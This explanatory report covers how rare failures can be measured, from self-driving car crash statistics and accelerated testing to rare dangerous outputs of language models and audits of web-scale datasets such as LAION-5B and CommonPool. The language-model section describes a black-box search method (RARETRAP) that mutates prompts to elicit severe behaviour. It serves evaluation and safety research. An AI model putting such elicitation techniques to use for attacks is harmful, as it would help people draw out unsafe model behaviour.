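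"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and sets a target of one per billion hours for self-driving cars. At 30 miles per hour, the paper estimates, a test would need to cover 30 million miles to show that a car matches human drivers and 30 billion to show that it meets the target. The 30 million figure is about a ninth of RAND's 275 million because the two estimates differ in two ways, each by a factor of three. The paper assumes a death rate three times as high as RAND's, and it counts the miles in which a driver would cause one death on average, while 95 percent confidence takes three times as many. At that confidence level, the paper's target would require 90 billion miles.

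The lemma shows how long a test must be, but the paper's conclusion that statistical validation is "infeasible" also depends on the size of the fleet. At 29 million miles a day, Tesla's customers would cover 90 billion miles in eight and a half years. But those miles would not count, because a person is watching the road and Tesla would change the software many times during those years.

### What breaks the calculation

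The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they all test the same system, and that they take place under conditions typical of its use. Real driving violates all three assumptions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of the planning software means starting the test again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. That is too strict in practice, since most of the evidence about a car's brakes still applies after a change to how it merges. But there is no standard way to calculate how much of the total evidence still applies. If a company started again with each release and drove 10 million miles on it without a death, it could show only that the release causes less than one death per 3.3 million miles, a limit about 28 times the human rate.

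Adding up a fleet's miles also overstates the number of independent trials. A thousand cars driving on the same dry day test their response to traffic a thousand times but sample only one day's weather. If a flood occurs on one day in a hundred, a fleet has a 37 percent chance of meeting none in a hundred days, however many cars it has. The cars also share software and therefore its defects, so failures like those of the seven Waymo cars that drove into construction lanes on 18 May are not independent.

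A developer also chooses where to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it could accumulate miles on empty roads where little can go wrong. If only 1 percent of a fleet's miles are on steep, narrow streets, the limit for those streets is 100 times weaker than the limit for the whole fleet. A clean record on dry roads sets no limit on failures in snow.

Some companies have tried to get more evidence from the same miles by counting disengagements, the times when a safety driver takes over from the software. These are much more frequent than crashes, but their frequency depends just as much on where the car drives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

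### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most evidence about driverless cars. Its safety website covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA and compares them with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. It weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most and counts every crash regardless of fault.

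Waymo shows its confidence intervals in graphs. The expected and actual numbers in this table are derived from its published reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those numbers, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
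| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, and they remain after some changes to the method. For example, Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

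The expected number of crashes depends heavily on the comparison group. The human rate of injury crashes is 6.7 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.0 in Phoenix, so a national average would mislead. It also depends on whether we count crashes or the vehicles involved in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, because comparing its cars with human crashes per mile would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

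The evidence is weaker for single cities. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. It drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which raises the upper limit to 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the absence of serious crashes in Atlanta does not yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

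Fatal crashes are rare, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test whether its rate differs from that of human drivers, so it groups them with serious injuries. At the rate the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for human drivers in four of these areas, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If the fleet were involved in two, the 95 percent interval for its expected number would run from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes the six expected at the human rate.

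The results also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, so they omit the construction-zone failures that led California to bar its cars from freeways. The injury and airbag counts also omit the April flood, because the car drove into water without hitting anything or hurting anyone. The cities where Waymo operates have little snow. Waymo also mostly pools its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare.

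Waymo's own researchers produced this analysis, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can download the list of crashes and match it to the federal reports, but they have to rely on the company for the mileage.

### The reservations of IIHS and insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the crash descriptions in federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many of these reports describe trivial contacts, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes in the final sample met this standard, counting doubtful cases.

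Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The sample was too small to draw firm conclusions about rarer kinds of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Over a longer record, Waymo's cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but only about one would be expected from human drivers over the same distance.

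They list several reasons for caution:

- **Limited areas.** Waymo drove in part of each urban area, while the human figures cover all of it. In the San Francisco region, for example, they include Oakland. The results may not apply to new cities or to other companies.
- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which reduces the number of people who could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.
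- **The human average.** The comparison group includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than this does not make a service "safe".
- **Missing mileage.** The mileage comes from Waymo. Other companies publish little or none, so the researchers could count the crashes of Cruise, a competitor that has since stopped operating driverless cars, but could not calculate a rate.

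In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute wants better federal data. Its own method requires several people to read every crash description, many of which are partly redacted, and its researchers consider this unsustainable as fleets grow.

The insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before insurers price automated miles differently from human-driven ones, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). A crash rate does not measure the cost of each crash. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors in exposed positions, so a minor collision may lead to a large repair bill. Waymo cites some claims data from a 25-million-mile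 study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

### Making rare events common

A tester can run fewer trials by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting the results for the change, a method called importance sampling. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of 10,000 scenes, and the car under test crashes in one of 100 such scenes. Its crash rate is then one in a million, so a tester would need 100 million ordinary scenes to observe about 100 crashes.

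In a simulator, the tester can make a car cut in during half of the scenes, which is 5,000 times as often as in reality. About 20,000 scenes then produce 100 crashes. Each crash therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, so the estimate is 100/5,000 = 0.02 crashes in 20,000 scenes, which is again one in a million.

Showing that a system is safe is harder when nobody knows in advance which situations cause crashes. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the surroundings act as an opponent that learns to cause failures. The method tracks how much more likely the opponent has made them. In a small grid world, where a program had to reach a goal without touching lava, the failure rate was about 0.4 percent. Ordinary sampling took an average of 19,306 attempts to reach a stable estimate, and the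 new method took 552. But the estimate leaves out any failure that the opponent never tries, and the proof that the method converges covers only problems with a finite number of states.

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues tested a real car this way in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Their method responds to the curse of rarity, which Feng and Liu also described. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments most likely to expose a weakness, and left uneventful moments out of the training. They then ran an automated car on physical test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. They reported that the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

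The correction depends on knowing how often each situation occurs in reality. If a car cuts in once in every 1,000 scenes but the correction assumes once in 10,000, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low, and further simulation will not reveal the error. The simulated drivers also have to react realistically to the particular car under test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a simulator that accurately predicts one driving program's accident rate. A new program may do something strange once in 100 million cases that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their confusion. Accelerated testing therefore reduces the number of trials but requires separate evidence that the simulator is realistic.

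### Counting earlier evidence

A developer usually has some evidence about a system before testing it. With Bayesian statistics, the developer can express this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, which gives an expected failure rate of α/β. If the system has k failures in n further units of testing, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n.

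When α is 1, the probability that the failure rate is below a limit λ is

1 − e^(−βλ)

This reaches 95 percent when βλ is about 3, so the rule of three applies again for a developer with no earlier evidence (β = 0). A developer whose earlier evidence is equivalent to 183 million clean miles would need 92 million more to reach RAND's 275 million.

Someone has to decide how much weight to give the earlier evidence. If simulated miles count as much as road miles, a developer can reach the target through simulation alone. Morton and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian 95 percent interval need not contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Their model also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests cover the conditions of use evenly.

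The model is used to decide how much to test, because testing can hurt people. The developer gains from reaching the required confidence but incurs a penalty for each accident during testing, so a test is not worth running if it is expected to cause too many accidents.

For very low failure rates, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior. Showing a rate of 10^-9 per hour by testing alone takes 3 billion hours, and a test of 100,000 hours is one thirty-thousandth of that. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that such a claim has to rest mostly on evidence other than testing.

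### Coverage of specified conditions

Developers can also argue that a system is safe because they have identified the conditions it will meet and tested it in each. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 hours of driving. If a car brakes in time in all 300 staged tests, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 1 percent. The situation then causes less than one failure in 10 million hours. Showing this through ordinary driving would take about 30 million hours.

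The risks of the listed conditions add up, so a hundred such conditions would together allow up to one failure in 100,000 hours, far above the aviation target. The argument also doesn't cover conditions that nobody listed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that developers may tune a system to pass the listed scenarios, and they call arguments that it will then handle similar ones "weak at best".

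The National Academies committee observes that machine-learning researchers usually assume the data already exists, but safety engineering requires someone to specify what data to collect and how good it must be. The committee wants developers to list the sources of variation in the environment where the system will operate, analyse an initial dataset to see what variation it contains, and use the differences to decide what to collect next. It finds that tools for this are still inadequate, and that few public datasets exist for safety-critical applications. Safety standards try to make the list of sources of variation and the data behind it open to examination.

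ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification from the International Organization for Standardization on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for developers to derive dataset requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, analyse how gaps or errors in the data could cause harm, and check the finished datasets against the dataset requirements. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data is complete and representative of them. The test data must be independent of the training data. Neither document gives a way to calculate a failure rate from how well the data covers the operating conditions, so a regulator still has to judge whether the list of conditions is good enough.

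Waymo similarly uses a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether to release software. After release, it uses its crash record to check whether the decision was sound. The crash record could hardly come first, because it does not exist until the cars are on the road.

A mathematical proof could in principle replace many tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose formal rules for planning, such as keeping a safe distance, and claim that with redundant sensors about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to reach 10^-9. This again depends on the sensors failing nearly independently. Proofs about the neural networks themselves are further away. The National Academies committee reports that researchers compare verification methods on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, and that these methods are orders of magnitude behind current vision models.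 They typically prove that small changes to an image will not alter the result, which does not cover larger changes such as a change in the weather. The committee does not consider it feasible to scale existing methods to large language models.

### Rare behaviour in language models

The rule of three applies to language models too. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3 million test conversations, its rate of dangerous answers is probably below one in a million. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could still produce a thousand a day. This estimate also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and people who want a dangerous answer will look for questions the developer did not test.

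In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used tests to predict rare failures among the far larger number of questions a model receives in use. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and a dangerous one the next time. They estimated the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test question, even when it never appeared in an ordinary answer. They then examined how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions, and extended the trend to the number expected in use. For example, if the worst of 1,000 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, they might predict from the trend that the worst of a million will have a one in ten chance. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had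 tested.

This method assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and that the trend continues beyond the data. It would miss a new type of attack unlike any of the test questions. The tester also needs a way to measure very small probabilities, which is easier with access to the model's internal probabilities than with its text alone.

A newer method needs only the text. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model exceeds a chosen level of bad behaviour. They measured very long answers and endless repetition, which waste computing power. Their method, RARETRAP, works as follows:

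1. It draws a list of random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second, openly available model to turn it into a prompt.
2. It sends the prompt to the model under test and scores how severe the response is.
3. It keeps the most severe responses, say the worst tenth, and makes small random changes to the numbers behind them. It accepts only changes whose responses are at least as severe as the current cut-off.
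4. It repeats this with higher cut-offs until it reaches the chosen level, then multiplies the proportions.

If the method keeps the worst tenth three times and half of the final responses exceed the level, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found severe behaviour in all twelve, in some cases with as few as 200 prompts.

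The probability applies to the artificial prompts, which may not resemble anything a user would type. Changing the second model changes the prompts and can change the result substantially, so Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They also made each model always choose its most likely next token, whereas many services add some randomness. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to the unwanted behaviour. Answer length works as a score, but a model either reveals a password or does not, so there are no intermediate scores to guide the search.

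## Can a dataset of billions of items be audited?

One person would need about 1,600 years without sleep to view the five billion captioned images in LAION-5B for ten seconds each. A thousand people working full-time would need about seven years. Auditors therefore either examine a sample or use software to search the whole dataset for particular things.

A random sample is good for measuring anything common. If 2,000 of 10,000 randomly chosen images have the wrong caption, the share in the whole dataset is very probably between 19 and 21 percent. This precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on whether the dataset has a million items or a trillion.

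Rare bad items are much harder to rule out. If an auditor checks 10,000 random items and finds no bad ones, the share of bad items is probably below 0.03 percent, by the rule of three. In a dataset of five billion, that still allows up to 1.5 million bad items. To show that there are fewer than 1,000, the auditor would have to check 15 million items and find no bad ones. At ten seconds per item, this would take nearly five years of nonstop work.

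Sampling can therefore show that a defect is uncommon but not that it is absent. Whether that is enough depends on the defect. A million and a half blurry photographs among five billion would barely affect a model. But a picture of someone's passport can harm that person however large the dataset is. A few hundred documents planted by an attacker would almost never appear in a sample.

### Sampling the parts separately

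Auditors can learn more from a small sample if they divide the dataset first. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues took 205 single-language collections from five public datasets of multilingual web text and had volunteers judge about 100 sentences from each collection. Fifteen collections contained no usable text, and fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable in 87 collections. Many collections had the wrong language label. The problems were worst in less widely used languages. Even people who didn't speak a language well could often spot them.

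A hundred sentences give only a rough figure. If 50 are usable, the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, but that is accurate enough to show that a collection is in poor condition. A random sample of the combined text would have hidden the problem, because a language that makes up 0.04 percent of the text would contribute only about four sentences to a sample of 10,000. The method requires auditors to know in advance which divisions matter. Web text often comes sorted by language, but not by whether its medical advice is out of date.

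Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared two datasets to see whether the larger one had more hateful content. LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, and LAION-2B-en has about 2 billion with English captions. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A classifier called pysentimiento gave each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeting particular people and being aggressive. The researchers counted a caption as bad if any of the three exceeded 0.5.

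The share of bad captions was 0.298 percent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in the larger one, a relative increase of 15 percent, or 46 more bad captions in every 100,000. Birhane and colleagues report about 12 percent because they cautiously compare the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other.

Those narrow intervals account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 1,000, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of the captions it flagged. The researchers did not examine the images in this comparison. The larger dataset did slightly worse, but the researchers point out that LAION, the German non-profit that built both datasets, had loosened its filter for how well a caption must match its image. That may explain the difference, and two datasets are too few to establish a trend.

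An earlier version of the paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), compared two models of the same design, one trained on each dataset. Each model matched 597 portrait photographs to one of eight labels, "human being" and seven offensive ones such as "criminal". The model trained on the larger dataset labelled 77 percent of Black men "criminal", compared with 14 percent for the other model. An audit of the data is a poor guide to how a model will behave, since nobody could have predicted such a jump from 46 extra bad captions in 100,000. Those captions may not have caused the jump, because the model trained on the larger dataset was also trained on about two and a half times as many examples, counting repeats.

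### Software that checks every item

Software can examine every item if the auditor can specify what to look for. The simplest method is hashing, which turns each file into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Sorting the fingerprints places identical files next to each other. A program can also compare them with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, so that nobody has to open the images.

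An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it misses a resized copy. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes only a little when someone resizes or compresses an image, which lets the program match near-copies. For text, a common method called MinHash works as follows:

1. The program lists every short phrase, of five words for example, in each document.
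2. It applies 100 different hash functions to the phrases and keeps the smallest value from each.
3. It compares the 100 values of two documents. The chance that any one value matches equals the share of the documents' distinct phrases that appear in both, so 80 matches suggest an overlap of about 80 percent.

In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues used counting and search to analyse ten large text corpora. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. Birhane and colleagues cite a duplicate rate of nearly 30 percent for LAION-2B-en. The two figures probably differ because the first covers only captions, and different images can share a caption. Even a count of exact copies depends on what the auditor compares. Hashing misses paraphrases and translations, and matching against a list of known images cannot find images that are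 not on the list.

A second method is to build an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes 5 trillion tokens of text with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the sorted entries are "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog", so both occurrences of "the" are adjacent. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the list. Halving 5 trillion entries down to one takes about 43 steps, so a count takes a fraction of a second.

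An exact search finds only the words the auditor types. Someone who searches for a disease by its English name will miss misspellings, names in other languages and text inside images. The auditor also has to think of what to search for. An index can show within a second that a corpus contains a particular exam question, but it cannot list everything that should worry the auditor.

Classifiers can recognise things that no list or search phrase describes, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes across billions of items. LAION's classifier for sexually explicit images correctly classified 96.1 percent of 3,000 images that people had labelled. At that error rate, it would misclassify about 226 million of the 5.8 billion items in LAION-5B. The classifier also processes only images, not captions. Birhane and colleagues found that 0.24 percent of the captions in the part of LAION-2B-en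 it rated safe were still probably hateful, and some extremely abusive captions accompanied inoffensive pictures.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known audit of a web-scale dataset combined all these methods, because none would have worked alone. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Thiel did the work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. Companies had used parts of LAION-5B to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

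1. The search began with entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as probably unsafe. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), Stanford examined more than 32 million entries.
2. PhotoDNA compared these images with databases of known abuse images.
3. For each match, the software retrieved the images most similar to it. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* describes one case in which 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates.
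4. Child protection organisations confirmed matches where they could. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media reported that the team identified 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The team considered this a significant undercount because the search had skipped every image that the first classifier rated safe, and many links no longer worked.

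LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later. It compared the fingerprints of its images with 16.2 million from two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, about one item in 2.6 million, and kept about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. A random sample of 10,000 items would have had about a 1 in 260 chance of including even one of these links.

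LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. But the figure covers only material that someone had already found and listed, and LAION's own counts show how incomplete such lists can be. The two organisations' fingerprints matched 1,129 and 18 items, or at most 1,147 of the 2,236, so at least 1,089 were found only with the fingerprints from Stanford. LAION also used cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies. The true number is unknown, and Thiel's expectation of an undercount seems at least as reasonable as LAION's claim of an upper bound.

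Publishing the correction was difficult. Comparing the old and new versions reveals which links LAION removed, so removing only the illegal ones would have left a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries as well, to make the illegal links hard to find. It could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, only urge them to delete or clean them.

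### Personal data in CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They used a random subset of 12.8 million, or 0.1 percent. One program extracted text from the images, another looked for names and patterns such as card numbers, and the researchers then inspected the results by hand. They found passports, driving licences, credit cards with their security codes and children's birth certificates.

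Counting the résumés in the dataset took a lot of manual work even after an automated search. The keyword search returned 3,770 hits, and 3,634 of the images could still be downloaded. Only 805 showed a legible résumé, cover letter or similar document that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a real person online who matched on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. The search covered 0.1 percent of the dataset, so they estimated about 168,000 such documents in the whole, with a confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. This is a minimum, because the search used English keywords and the count excluded people without a public profile. Some of the documents disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

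CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, using a detector that found about 91 percent of faces in a test by the dataset's creators. At that rate, it would miss about 90 million faces out of a billion. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million images in CommonPool show faces that the detector missed.

They also found that many image links no longer work, a problem that sampling and search cannot solve. CommonPool and LAION-5B consist of links and captions, so each user has to download the images from the original websites. By April 2025, two years after CommonPool's release, 21.4 percent of the links in the subset had failed. In about a fifth of those failures, the website refused access. Someone who audits the dataset today therefore sees a different collection from the one a developer used to train a model in 2023.

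### Documentation

With these tools, a large corpus can be easier to audit than a small one. An index lets anyone count how often a particular person, hospital or exam question appears in trillions of tokens. But if a company trains a model on 10,000 images of unknown origin, someone could view them all in 28 hours and still not know who took them, whether the people in them consented, or what the company had removed beforehand. The files do not contain this information, so the people who assembled the dataset have to record it.

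A search tool also has drawbacks that a written description does not. LAION offered one so that people could find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal, but Hong and colleagues point out that anyone could use it to collect information about someone else. Large indexes also need a lot of storage and computing power. Birhane and colleagues could not afford to download and check all the images in LAION-2B-en, although the dataset was free.

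Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form of documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet explains why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. The idea became popular, but many datasets still lack most of this information.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, a study first published in 2023, checked 100 popular datasets on four hosting sites against a list based largely on datasheets. For each question, they recorded whether the page offering the download had an answer. Very few datasets reached 50 percent. The pages were good at explaining how to use the data and poor at explaining where it came from:

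| Information | Share of datasets whose page has it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have used the dataset | 95% |
| Number of items | 90% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Whether the people in it consented (only datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| List of known errors | 0% |

The study measures whether an answer exists but doesn't check whether it is true. It also leaves out academic papers, which may describe the datasets more fully. Its results suggest that size is not the main reason for poor documentation, because many popular datasets on these sites are small. The best-documented dataset, a collection of news articles, has only about 300,000 items.

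The records that describe a dataset can also be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources to establish their licence terms. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported in 2023 that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of the datasets and that error rates exceeded 50 percent. The group could correct these records because the datasets and their sources were public.

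A datasheet can also be honest without being very informative. CommonPool's creators wrote in theirs that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data, but readers could not tell whether the dataset held a hundred résumés or a hundred thousand until outsiders counted them.

### Why creators choose scale over care

For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had built well-known datasets, including LAION-5B, Common Crawl (an archive of web pages) and C4, a large text corpus made from it. Several said they could not check what their datasets contained. One of C4's creators told them, "At some point, the dataset becomes too large to audit".

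The creators accepted this partly because many of them believed that larger datasets produce better models and that many good examples would outweigh the bad ones. Users also pressed them for more data. A member of the Common Crawl team described complaints that even its archive was not big enough. He said that the team preferred to improve future collections rather than clean the old ones, although people still use those.

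Checking data also costs more than collecting it. Most creators worked in very small teams with limited budgets, and some had to meet conference deadlines or feared that a rival would publish first. Even in one small project, a dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture, the creator had wanted equal numbers of men and women but kept all the recordings, most of them of men, because the team did not want to discard data it had already paid for.

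In 2022, Orr and Crawford spoke mostly to people at universities and non-profit organisations. Employees of private companies were generally reluctant to take part. Those companies may check their data more carefully, since they have more money and more to lose, but outsiders have little evidence either way.

### Size and secrecy

Comparing LAION-400M with the dataset OpenAI used to train CLIP separates the effect of size from that of secrecy. Both contain 400 million captioned images, and LAION built its dataset as an open counterpart to OpenAI's. Birhane and colleagues could measure hateful captions in LAION-400M, but they could test only the finished CLIP model because OpenAI has not released its images or captions. LAION-5B is more than ten times as large as OpenAI's dataset, yet outsiders found abuse images in it and LAION removed them.

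The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the 3-trillion-token text corpus Dolma in 2023 together with the software that filtered it. Anyone can search the text, repeat the filtering and dispute the results. Nobody outside DeepSeek can do this for the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4, which the company describes in two broad categories. A dataset a thousandth the size, described the same way, would be no easier for outsiders to check.

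Most commercial developers appear to disclose little. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The drop exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers added harder questions and companies they had not scored before. The index also gives companies credit for disclosing information even if no one can verify it.

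Publishing a dataset exposes its creators to criticism and legal risk that secretive companies avoid. LAION had to withdraw its dataset because outsiders could examine it, whereas a private dataset with the same images would have attracted no attention. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may encourage developers to disclose even less. Developers can also have legitimate reasons to withhold data. For example, releasing a hospital's training images could violate its patients' privacy. A developer can instead give only selected auditors access to the data.

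Even when a dataset is open, its size limits what auditors can find. They can measure common defects and find known items in a dataset of any size, but among billions of items they are likely to miss rare defects that nobody has thought to look for. In a dataset of 10,000 items, they could find those defects by looking at every item.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California require developers to disclose information about training data. The EU's AI Act also gives authorities access to some of the data itself.

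| Rule | Start date | What the developer provides | Who can inspect the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, summary of training content | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market | A public summary | The rule gives nobody access |
| AI Act, Article 10 on data governance | December 2027 or August 2028 | Documentation for the authorities | National supervisory authorities |
| California's AB 2013 | January 2026 | A public summary | The rule gives nobody access |

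The EU summary applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of internet domains they collected material from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. All developers give the amount of data in very broad ranges and may describe private datasets only in general terms.

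A newspaper can look for its own website on such a list, and a researcher can audit a public dataset that a developer names. If a website is missing, its owner cannot tell whether the developer never used it or placed it among the other 90 percent. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the list is accurate. Some might catch a false statement by getting a model to reproduce text from an unlisted source, but they cannot use this test to check for sources that the model does not reproduce.

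AB 2013 covers generative AI systems available to Californians, including those released since 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of where their datasets came from or who owns them, how many items they contain (a general range is enough), when the developer collected them, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted work. Almost any developer that trains on web pages could truthfully say that its data includes both, so a reader learns very little from that answer. The law has no provision for checking the answers, so an outsider can verify even less than under the EU rule.

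Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. It covers most of the listed uses from December 2027 and systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article sets no numerical limits, so developers and authorities will have to agree on what counts as sufficient.

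Unlike the two disclosure rules, the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems allow someone other than the developer to verify claims about the data. The authorities can demand access to the training and test datasets, and with enough staff and computing power they could check every item using hashing, search and classifiers. They would still miss defects they did not think to look for. Patients and job applicants get no such access, so they would have to rely on the authorities to check.

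## Does a larger dataset dilute bad data?

The answer depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose tired labellers mark 5 percent of pedestrians as something else, a different object each time. These errors have no pattern for a model to learn, and the correct label remains by far the most frequent. Now suppose a labelling company's software marks every person in a wheelchair as a bicycle. A model can learn this mistake because it is consistent, and ten times as many images from the same company would contain ten times as many examples of it.

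### Random labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept the number of correctly labelled images fixed and added images with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one still recognised 91 percent of test digits.

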